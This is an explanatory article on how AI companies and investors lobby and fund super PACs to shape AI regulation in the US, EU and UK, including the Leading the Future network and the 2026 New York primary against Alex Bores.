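# AI industry lobbying and political spending against national AI restrictions

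## Who resists AI restrictions, and by what means

AI companies and their investors try to shape laws on advanced AI by lobbying governments and, in the United States, by also paying for election advertising. Much of this effort aims to stop, weaken or delay restrictions, meaning any binding rules on developing or releasing AI models, from reporting requirements to outright bans. Many of the same companies are active in Washington, Brussels and London, but their methods differ, largely because each place has its own election laws and lawmaking procedures.

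AI restrictions vary widely in how much they would burden a company. Transparency duties are the mildest. They require a developer to do something such as publish a safety plan or document how it trained a model, and otherwise let it carry on as before. Testing duties go further and require the developer to check a model for dangerous abilities before release. Licensing would require it to wait for a government's permission. A ban would forbid a kind of system altogether, such as superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at practically every mental task.

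Almost all the lobbying on record concerns rules far milder than a ban, so it offers only indirect evidence of how companies would respond to one. Extrapolating directly from it is risky because a company can negotiate the wording of a reporting requirement, but a ban leaves it much less to negotiate.

### The companies and what they could lose

Frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general AI models. A reporting duty takes up such a company's staff time and makes it give up some secrecy. A licence requirement could delay it by months in a race with its rivals, and a ban would take away the product its investors are paying for. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by the Campaign Legal Center, an American group that wants much tighter rules on election money, reports valuations of close to $1 trillion each for OpenAI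 and Anthropic, while the whole American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 (by some measures it has already passed $100 billion in 2026). Valuations that far above revenue depend on models that do not exist yet, so a rule that delays future models threatens more of the companies' value than one that adds paperwork to present ones.

Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia hold stakes in many AI companies, including small ones for which a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden. Chip and cloud companies have more to lose from limits on computing power than from transparency duties. Nvidia sells the processors that AI runs on, so a transparency duty would barely affect its sales, but a limit on how much computing power developers may use would directly reduce its orders. Trade associations represent many companies, which lets a member oppose a rule without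 putting its own name to the opposition.

European companies, notably Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, have built foundation models, large AI models that can be adapted to many uses (the EU's AI Act calls them general-purpose AI models). These companies are far smaller than the American developers, but they have had an advantage in Europe that the Americans lack, because a government may favour a domestic company as a national champion, a home-grown competitor to foreign firms.

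### Four means of influence

Election spending works through voters. Its main American vehicle is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Its spending, mostly on advertising, counts as independent expenditure, which is money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. The super PAC must report this spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Dark money groups also spend on elections. They are nonprofits, usually 501(c)(4) organizations under the tax code, that can spend on politics without naming their donors. Election spending can change who wins a seat, and it can also influence legislators who haven't been targeted but expect to be next.

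AI developers, executives and investors put more than $180 million into super PACs and dark money groups tied to the industry before the November 2026 midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center. Some of the donors also fund Leading the Future, the industry's best-known super PAC. The total includes gifts from Anthropic, which has supported some AI safety laws, so not all of it is money against restrictions.

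Companies pay in-house lobbyists or outside firms to influence officials already in office. These lobbyists give legislators and their staff arguments, research and draft wording. In Washington, one of their main goals has been preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. This could remove many state restrictions at once.

Lobbying through a home government is mainly a European tactic. A company persuades its national government that a proposed EU rule would hurt the country's industry, and that government then argues the case in the Council, where the member states sit. Mistral and Aleph Alpha did this in 2023. If enough governments hold out, the company doesn't need any votes in the European Parliament.

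Executives meet directly with the ministers who decide whether to introduce a bill, which requires no campaign money. They bring things a government wants, such as investment plans and technical knowledge.

People move between government posts and jobs in the industry that government regulates. Critics see this "revolving door" as one way that regulatory capture can happen, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Researchers at four universities looked for signs of capture in 100 news stories about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. They found 249 cases, which they sorted into 27 known patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. Among the most common were attempts to frame the debate, typically by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. The stories all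 came from around these few events between 2023 and 2025, so the counts reflect what journalists chose to cover. The cases are also mostly attempts, and the study does not establish how many of them changed a law.

Companies use whichever means are easy and effective in the local political system. American law lets them spend without limit on the election of individual legislators. In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and Parliament, Council and Commission usually settle the text in closed negotiations called trilogues, where one determined government can have a lot of influence. In Britain, the government controls most of Parliament's timetable, so a minister can in effect stop a bill by never introducing it, and the law caps what outsiders can spend at elections. AI companies employ lobbyists in all three capitals, and their methods look more different than they are because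 each system publishes different information. American filings give many dollar amounts but very little about meetings, while British ones list meetings but not lobbying budgets.

### American election and lobbying rules

The unlimited spending goes back to *Citizens United v. FEC*, which the Supreme Court decided in January 2010. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film critical of Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds for that kind of communication, or for speech that expressly urged people to elect or defeat a federal candidate. The Court struck down this ban. It had earlier accepted limits on contributions to candidates because a contribution can be given in exchange for a promise, but it held that independent expenditures, even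 by corporations, "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". According to the FEC's summary, the ruling left in place the disclosure requirements and the ban on corporate contributions to candidates.

Two months after *Citizens United* dealt with spending, a federal appeals court dealt with fundraising in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. According to the FEC, the court held that limits on individual contributions to groups making only independent expenditures violated the First Amendment. Super PACs grew out of the two rulings together. An individual could give a federal candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to the policy-tracking site PolicyRisk, and a corporation could give a candidate nothing, but either may give a super PAC any amount.

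The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations as barred from giving to these committees. The ban affects AI companies that hold federal contracts, though their executives can still give their own money.

Groups must report the spending itself quickly. Under the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee must report within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000. From 20 days before the vote until the final day, the threshold is $1,000 and the deadline is 24 hours. Under the FEC's *How to report*, nonprofits and other groups that are not political committees must also file a 48-hour report once they reach $10,000. Figures for how much a group spent for or against a candidate are therefore among the most reliable political data.

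Figures on who paid are less complete. Super PACs must name their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* points out that the original source of the money may stay hidden. If a company gives to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's report may list only the nonprofit. The FEC's data also cover only federal races. Money spent on state legislators, who have written many of America's AI rules, is reported in state disclosure systems.

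A separate law, the Lobbying Disclosure Act, covers lobbying. Under the US House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025), a lobbying firm must register for a client once it expects to earn more than $3,500 from that client's lobbying work in a quarter, and a company with in-house lobbyists must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A person counts as a lobbyist only if they contact covered officials more than once and spend at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. Most career civil servants are not covered officials. An executive who visits senators twice a year will not be named in the company's filings, although the company must count the cost of the trips.

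Registered companies file every quarter, giving a good-faith estimate of their lobbying costs rounded to the nearest $10,000. Several features of that number affect any comparison:

- It includes fees to outside firms and the lobbying share of trade association dues. The firms and associations file reports too, so adding all the filings together counts some money twice.
- Under the standard method it leaves out the cost of buying advertising space, even for a campaign that asks citizens to contact Congress about a bill. If the ads mention no candidate, the FEC will not have the figure either.
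- Companies may choose to use tax-law definitions instead, and then they must include state and grassroots lobbying. Two companies' totals may measure different things.
- It is a single total for all subjects. Filings name the bills and issues, but nobody can read from them how much of Google's or Meta's lobbying money went on AI and how much on, for example, tax.

The filings also identify the chambers of Congress and the agencies that lobbyists contacted, without naming the members or officials they spoke to.

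The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, checks the accuracy of a sample of lobbying disclosures each year. Its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), which drew on 101 quarterly reports, estimates that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of filings. But about 22% of filings, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, may not have properly disclosed a lobbyist's past government job, so counts of former officials based on these forms are probably too low. The audit does not search for people who should have registered but never did.

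### EU rules on contact with lobbyists

The EU keeps a Transparency Register of organisations that try to influence its policies, and makes access to officials depend on registration. Since 1 January 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) has extended this rule to all staff with management functions, down to heads of unit, who may meet only registered lobbyists. Within two weeks they must publish the date, place, participants and subject of each meeting, with minutes of the main points and positions. The Good Lobby, a nonprofit that campaigns on lobbying rules, says 1,500 officials now publish their meetings, up from about 400.

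That change came too late for the fight over the AI Act's text, which mostly took place in 2023. It does cover later lobbying of the Commission over the Code of Practice and the Digital Omnibus. The Code tells providers of general-purpose AI models how they can meet their duties under the Act, and the Omnibus is the Commission's November 2025 package of amendments to EU digital laws, including the AI Act.

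The European Parliament has looser rules on meetings with lobbyists. In a 2024 report, reposted by AALEP, the European Court of Auditors found that Parliament did not generally require lobbyists to register before individual meetings with members and staff.

The larger gap concerns national governments. The Commission's decision exempts meetings with member states' public authorities, on the ground that they "pursue the general interest". If a company persuades ministers in Paris or Berlin and those ministers then press the Commission, the publication rule covers neither conversation. Member states have signed a political declaration on contacts with their own delegations in Brussels, and the EU Transparency Register lists it among its measures. Researchers tracing influence through a home government must rely on national registers, document requests and leaks, and they will tend to find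 the cases that somebody had a reason to expose.

### British spending caps and ministers' meetings

British law limits what parties and campaigners may spend. According to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?*, a party can spend £54,010 for each constituency it contests, or just over £34 million if it stands everywhere in Great Britain. Groups that campaign without fielding candidates have a much lower limit, which is £762,130 for a UK-wide campaign according to Transparency International UK. An American-style super PAC would reach that limit almost immediately. Foreign entities may spend no more than £700.

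The caps apply only in the 365 days before polling day, and they limit spending but not donations. Two donors gave £72 million of the £81.6 million that parties received in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Electoral Reform Society's *New donation figures make the case for capping political donations* (2026). That is more than twice what one party may spend on its national campaign in the year before an election. In September, backbench MPs called for a cap on individual donations in a motion, UK Parliament's *Political donations and campaign finance regulation*. The government's Representation of the People Bill would raise the maximum fine for breaking the spending rules from £20,000 to £500,000. The bill was still before the House of Lords in late November, with almost 300 government amendments so far, according to Picton and Hawley's *Loose ends* (2026).

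Records of ministers' meetings are the main public evidence of corporate access. Departments publish them quarterly under the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025). Each entry gives the minister, date, outside organisation and purpose, usually in about a line. Publication may come three months after the quarter ends, so a meeting on 1 January can remain undisclosed until the end of June. Spotlight on Corruption (2024) records that the Committee on Standards in Public Life and a parliamentary committee had urged monthly publication, but the government kept the quarterly cycle.

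Departments' lists of ministers' meetings omit much contact. Departments leave out the names of company representatives and normally also leave out meetings at party conferences, which they treat as political. They need not list a reception or site visit unless they judge that the minister had a substantial discussion there. For a large roundtable, they may publish a collective label instead of naming the attendees. They also withhold meetings that freedom-of-information exemptions would protect, including the exemptions for unfinished policy and commercial interests, both of which could easily apply to talks about a future AI bill. A count of listed meetings is therefore a minimum, and it does not show what anyone asked for.

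Published records cover even less of the lobbying below ministerial level. The Cabinet Office's *business expenses, hospitality and meetings for senior officials, October to December 2025* (2026) covers permanent secretaries, directors general and a few categories of director, so it can miss the officials who draft policy day to day. The Cabinet Office's *special advisers' gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures* (2026) covers the political aides who work closest to ministers, but it includes their meetings with newspaper editors and not those with AI companies. A lobbyist could win over an adviser in a series of office meetings without appearing in the published data, unless the adviser also received a declarable lunch or gift.

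## How American AI super PACs raise and spend money

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and a plan to support friendly politicians in both parties (Fortune, 2025). Its central super PAC collects most of the money and passes it to two others, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones, which pay for the advertising. The network also includes a dark money nonprofit, Build American AI, which promotes the industry's policies. Late in the 2026 campaign, the network added another super PAC, Building the Future, to support candidates who favour data centres.

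Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, run the network, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. Moffatt co-founded the Republican firm Targeted Victory. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods Leading the Future has copied.

### The case for one national rulebook

Moffatt and Vlasto told Axios that they choose candidates for their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI that creates American jobs" and protects users, families and communities. According to the Axios report, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, they also present rapid development and light regulation as crucial to economic security and the race against China. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* quotes them describing their opponents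 as a "vast force" that wants to slow down AI deployment and "erect a patchwork of regulation".

The argument for uniform rules is reasonable. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so 50 sets of duties could mean 50 compliance reviews of one product, and the cost would fall hardest on small companies. The industry also argues that differing state rules would slow development and give China an advantage, as Stan (2026) explains in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. A company can want uniform rules without wanting weak ones, since a federal law could in principle be stricter than any state's.

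But the two leaders' statements don't list the duties a federal law should contain, and they ask for light regulation. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their own AI laws. Whether that is fair depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. If Congress overrode them before setting federal duties, developers would have fewer obligations in the meantime, whatever the network intends.

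### The donors

Four people gave about 99% of the money the network's super PACs have reported raising from outside the network. The table combines the gifts listed on Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* page, part of writer Molly White's election-money tracker, with those NOTUS found in filings for the end of 2025.

| Donor | Date | Receiving super PAC | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
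| Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | 22 August 2025 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | 12 September 2025 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Ron Conway, founder of the investment firm SV Angel | 21 October 2025 | Think Big | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, company of the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale | by 31 December 2025 | American Mission | $250,000 |
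| Marc Andreessen | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Ben Horowitz | 11 February 2026 | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |

The tracker also records $100,000 from an AI company. The company is probably Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, because the network named it among its main donors.

Sources differ on whether Andreessen and Horowitz gave their own money or their firm's. NOTUS describes the 2025 gifts as personal. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the large technology companies, describes the 2026 gifts as a partner donation from the firm. The watchdog Public Citizen counts $50.1 million in corporate money for Leading the Future, which fits the filings only if the founders' $50 million counts as the firm's. A total that lists the firm and its founders as separate donors counts the same $50 million twice.

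In the filings, the gifts come from OpenAI's president and his wife, the Brockmans, as individuals and not from the company, though news reports often call the network OpenAI-backed.

### From the central super PAC to the advertisements

Leading the Future itself spends little on advertising. It transferred $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission in late 2025, and another $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it gave them $10 million each, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The total of $20 million each matches the count in Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), a Bellingcat investigation. Koltai puts the total Leading the Future had paid out by early November at about $52 million.

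The party arms then report what they spend for or against each candidate. Citation Needed counts $37.6 million in 243 independent expenditures across 50 races. Think Big spent $18.7 million of that, American Mission $16.3 million and Building the Future $2.5 million.

Having one arm for each party has practical advantages. A federal campaign ad must name the committee that paid for it, so a Democratic voter sees the name Think Big and would have to look up its filings to learn that the same donors also pay for Republican ads. Separate arms may also help with hiring, because most established campaign consultants work for only one party and can lose clients if they help the other.

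Building the Future began running ads only in mid-October. The tracker shows $2.5 million in spending by the group but no receipts, so the public could see its ads before a list of its donors. Citation Needed says the group draws on the same core backers as the rest of the network.

Build American AI works on opinion about policy. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) announced its launch in October 2025 with a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal instead of state regulation. Transformer puts the cost of its advertising for preemption at $10 million. As NOTUS explains, a nonprofit may run "issue ads" that name candidates and criticise their record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it generally owes only an annual return to the tax authorities with its total receipts. (Broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before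 an election are an exception, and the sponsor must report them to the FEC.)

The nonprofit has also paid for messages that don't look like advertising. In April 2026 a marketing agency offered lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, using sample scripts from Build American AI, according to *The Influence Machine*, citing Taylor Lorenz's reporting in Wired. The agency wanted influencers with "left-of-center" audiences, and viewers would not have learned who was paying.

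Some of the nonprofit's money came from the super PAC. NOTUS lists a $5 million gift alongside the first transfers to the party arms, although the super PAC's balance at the end of 2025 rules out a third transfer of that size before January. Even with that gift, a $10 million advertising campaign would need at least another $5 million from donors the public cannot identify.

### Why the published totals disagree

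In January 2026 the network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and still held $70 million in cash. The central super PAC reported raising $50.3 million in that period. Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts to the party arms bring the reported total to about $51 million, so roughly $74 million of the announced money does not appear in the super PACs' filings.

Some of that could be money given to the nonprofit, and some could be pledges that donors had not yet paid. According to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), the super PACs entered the year with a combined $49.6 million, about $20 million less than the $70 million in cash that the network said it had. If the network's figure was right, the nonprofit probably held the difference. The remaining $54 million or so must then have been either unpaid pledges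 or money the nonprofit had already spent. Most of it seems more likely to have been pledges, because the nonprofit, Build American AI, had existed for only about two months.

The network's next announcement also suggests that it was counting pledges. In April it claimed to have raised more than $140 million, about $15 million more than the $125 million it claimed in January. Over the same three months, the super PAC reported $25 million in new gifts, all from Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm. Unless the network was rounding down heavily, its January total already included around $10 million of these gifts before they arrived. The Tech Oversight Project raised this possibility when the filing came out. *The Influence Machine* describes the $140 million as "contributions and commitments".

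Koltai also gives a total of $125 million, citing FEC filings, but the large gifts in those filings add up to $75 million. Koltai may have counted the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz twice, once under their names and once under the firm's, which would produce exactly $125 million. Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million has a smaller problem because it appears to count the first $5 million transfer to Think Big as new money.

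Outside donors therefore gave the federal super PACs about $76 million, by the best estimate. The central committee's later accounts are consistent with this. It raised $75.1 million and paid out about $52 million, which should leave around $23 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network ended the election with just over $20 million. No filing gives the nonprofit's budget, so the cost of the whole operation is unknown.

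Adding the $76 million that donors gave to the $37.6 million that the party arms spent on races would count money twice. White explains in *Tech Influence Watch* that contributions, committee funds and election spending are the same money at three stages.

### The strategy taken from Fairshake

Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections on behalf of cryptocurrency companies. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the group built up a very large reserve, used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and supported allies and possible allies in both parties.

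The reserve can influence legislators before anyone spends it. A legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill can see in the filings that a hostile group has $30 million available, many times what most House candidates could raise in response. Attacking one prominent opponent makes the threat credible and costs far less than attacking all of them. Supporting both parties gives the industry allies in Congress whichever party wins.

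Leading the Future followed this plan closely. By January 2026 it had entered two congressional races. In New York it opposed Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state AI safety laws. The act places reporting duties on frontier developers. In Texas it supported Chris Gober, a Republican who had been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC.

Later spending was just as lopsided. According to Citation Needed, the network spent $8.2 million against candidates, nearly all of it against Bores, who lost his primary in June, and none of it against Republicans. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Of that combined support, $5.2 million went to Senate candidate Darline Graham of South Carolina, and the network spent an average of about half a million dollars on each of the other 48 races.

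Much of the money spent supporting candidates went to those who were already likely to win. In one heavily Republican Texas district, American Mission stayed out of the first round of the primary. After Tom Sell won 40% of the vote, more than double any rival's share, the group spent about $579,000 supporting him in the first weeks of the runoff, according to The Texas Tribune. In the general election, too, the network spent mostly on safe seats.

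A sum of this size can matter in a primary for an open seat, where few voters know the candidates. American Mission paid for nearly half of all advertising on Gober's behalf. The money's possible effect in a safe seat in November is less clear. Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the network may want "a few friends in Congress", because members who can stop a bill are as useful to it as members who can pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told Axios that the aim was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

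Two specialists who spoke to The Texas Tribune disagreed about how such spending works. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the groups elect "kindred spirits" who already share their views and make little effort to persuade anyone else. On that account, they gain influence only through the seats they help to win, and new members rarely control what Congress votes on. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice thinks the effect is wider, because legislators who received nothing "may be afraid of making them angry". The Texas primaries fit Roberts's description well. The attack on Bores makes more sense on Vandewalker's account, since $8 million is a lot to spend to keep one newcomer out of the 435-member House unless other legislators are meant to notice.

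### Why the advertisements rarely mention AI

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns from the midterms. In one, Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams could be trusted because he had "fought back against MAGA". In another, American Mission praised Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Both committees got their money from Leading the Future, and neither ad mentioned AI.

Many ads come no closer to mentioning AI than a phrase that could apply to almost any industry. The Texas Tribune found that Gober's television ad mentioned technology investment to "defeat China", and one for Jessica Steinmann, another Texas Republican, included a promise to "promote and advance American innovation".

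One likely reason is that AI is unpopular. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. In another poll, of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had received help from an AI super PAC. A rival super PAC commissioned that poll, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote, so the true effect is probably smaller.

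Unpopularity cannot be the whole explanation, though. Committees funded by Public First, the rival network that wants stronger safeguards, also ran ads that did not mention AI, even though public opinion is closer to their position. Campaign consultants choose messages to win the race, and in a party primary those are usually about the candidate's loyalty to the party or opposition to the other side.

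This makes the election results hard to interpret. If a candidate wins after a million dollars of advertising about Donald Trump, the result provides very little evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, though the winner will still know who paid for the ads.

### Meta's super PACs and state elections

Meta has its own super PACs, separate from Leading the Future, and uses them in state elections. In 2025 it formed Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California for its home state and the American Technology Excellence Project for races elsewhere. State legislatures write many American AI rules, so they are an obvious target for a company worried about restrictions.

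The Texas Tribune reported that a Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on Texas state primaries by spring 2026, including races for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. That is much less than the $8.2 million spent against Bores, but state legislative campaigns usually cost much less than congressional ones. The spending may have little to do with restrictions on AI models. Meta owns data centre campuses in Texas, and the leaders of both legislative chambers have made data centres a priority for the 2027 session amid concern about the state's water supply.

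Leading the Future has also entered state politics. In early 2026 it moved $3 million to a new committee, American Mission Florida. The Tech Oversight Project expected the committee to spend on the race for governor.

### Payments through new Delaware companies

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, used shell companies to hide who really received their money. Federal committees must report the recipients and purposes of their payments.

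The super PACs' own reports show that Think Big had made 96.8% of its payments, over $6.4 million, to a company called Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had made 94.4% of its payments, over $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day in 2025, a few weeks before the super PACs began to spend millions on ads. Both companies gave mail centres as their addresses, as Bloomberg Government reported in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

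The complaint covered about $10.5 million. The figure of more than $30 million comes from Sledge's later analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, American Mission had by then paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge, and Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern, for services including media placement, ad production and consulting. The Think Big figure slightly exceeds the roughly $20.5 million the committee is known to have received, so it may contain an error or reflect a later transfer. The total would be well above $30 million either way.

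The legal dispute is about whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real suppliers. A committee that hires a genuine advertising firm can normally report its payment to that firm and leave out the firm's subcontractors. The Campaign Legal Center argues in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) that neither company appears to be a genuine commercial vendor working at arm's length from the super PAC that pays it. If that is right, the committees had to name the consultants, pollsters and ad makers who did the work. The dates and percentages make the suspicion reasonable, but the Center infers the rest from how little information is available about the two companies.

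The Campaign Legal Center suggests that the suppliers may not want attention for working against AI regulation or for working for a network that supports both parties. It has filed similar complaints against a super PAC active in Democratic primaries and a Republican congressional candidate in Texas, so the alleged practice is not limited to the AI industry.

Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal but did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. In late October the FEC had too few commissioners to act on complaints, so it could not clear or penalise the two super PACs before the election.

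## What super PAC money achieved in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures Stan reports from the tracker Tech Influence Watch. Leading the Future spent slightly less than half of that. Most of the rest came from groups that say they want stronger rules, chiefly Public First, a rival network backed by Anthropic. Two parts of the AI industry therefore spent a lot of this money against each other.

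Published spending totals vary, mostly because they cover different dates and committees. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) counted at least $44 million from just the two largest networks by the end of June. Tech Influence Watch's count for all AI-focused committees had reached $55.5 million by mid-August, according to Jenkins's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Another common figure, $250 million, includes about $170 million spent by the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). None of these totals covers state races, where AI groups were also active. Leading the Future, for example, paid for a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida (WYSU, 2026).

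### Early wins in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won several early primaries. In Texas, Chris Gober won the Republican nomination for an open House seat after the network spent about $372,000 airing an ad for him, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In North Carolina, it helped Laurie Buckhout win a crowded Republican primary. In Illinois, it spent more than $1 million supporting Melissa Bean, a former congresswoman, who beat several candidates to her left in a Democratic primary. Zac Moffatt, one of the network's two leaders, told Fox News that "our recent success across other primaries" had allowed it to expand into more races.

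By early July the network's candidates had won 25 of 26 completed primaries, by CNBC's count, with Jesse Jackson Jr. the only loser. But candidates backed by Public First, which disagrees with the network about how strictly governments should regulate AI, had won 10 of 11. These records suggest that both networks were choosing likely winners. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry group Chamber of Progress, made a similar point in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), saying that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win.

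Money could have mattered more for Gober, Buckhout and Bean, since none of them was an incumbent. Buckhout won her primary but lost in November to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, so her primary win did not give the network an ally in Congress.

Juliana Stratton won the Democratic primary for the Senate in Illinois even though Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, spent more than $10 million against her. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto groups' spending became a controversy in the campaign, although their ads seldom mentioned either industry.

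### The New York 12th District primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, was the only candidate whom Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and his version was stricter than the final one. According to CNBC, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought the act closer to a California law. Leading the Future then supported the act but still opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

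The network announced its campaign against him in November 2025, when he was running for the Manhattan House seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. It presented the attack as a warning to others, promising to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who acted similarly, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

The network spent about $8.2 million attacking Bores, more than a fifth of its total spending on federal races. Other super PACs spent $19.2 million supporting him, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money*.

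Sources agree closely on how much was spent against Bores but not on how much was spent for him. Politico reports that Public First spent roughly $12 million, while Stan puts the figure at about $15 million. Sledge reports that the two main networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million. The figures may differ partly because Public First sometimes gives money to other super PACs, as it did in Scott Wiener's congressional race in San Francisco, and sources can attribute that money either to Public First or to the committee that bought the ads. Whichever figure is right, several million dollars of the spending for Bores came from other groups that favour stricter AI rules.

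The ads for and against Bores were mostly about political controversies other than AI and gave voters little information about what either side wanted from AI law. Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the attacks on him false and defamatory. News outlets, unlike the ads, treated the race as a contest over AI, and Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

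On 23 June, Micah Lasher, another Democratic assemblyman, won the five-way race with 39% of the vote, and Bores came a close second. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" involved that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", according to Rogelberg. By October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

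#### Who won?

Leading the Future achieved its stated goal of keeping Bores out of Congress, but it gained very little in policy. The district's new member holds much the same views on AI as Bores and is further from the industry on data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that the network should have supported Bores. In its election-night statement, the network didn't mention Bores and spoke of supporting "strong and smart guardrails".

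Public First also lost, even though it spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him. Its co-leader, Brad Carson, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" for the wider movement, because it had shown that supporters of AI safety could raise large sums. Kovacevich dismissed this as spin, telling Politico that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". He has a point, but the loss is tolerable for a network that wants stricter AI laws, because the winner co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

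It isn't clear that the attack decided the race. According to Rogelberg, Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, argued that the attack helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning.

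Calvin's argument is plausible, but Bores's rise in the polls has at least two other possible causes. He began as one of several little-known candidates in a long campaign, and he later had $19 million of advertising supporting him. Some of that money probably came because Leading the Future had attacked him, so the attack may have helped him indirectly even if no voter reacted to it. Neither the network nor its targets could assume that every attack would attract money in this way.

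### The retreat to safe seats

The two main AI super PAC networks had spent $8.5 million on the general election by 26 October, compared with $50.7 million on the primaries, according to The Intercept. The Intercept also compared spending records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

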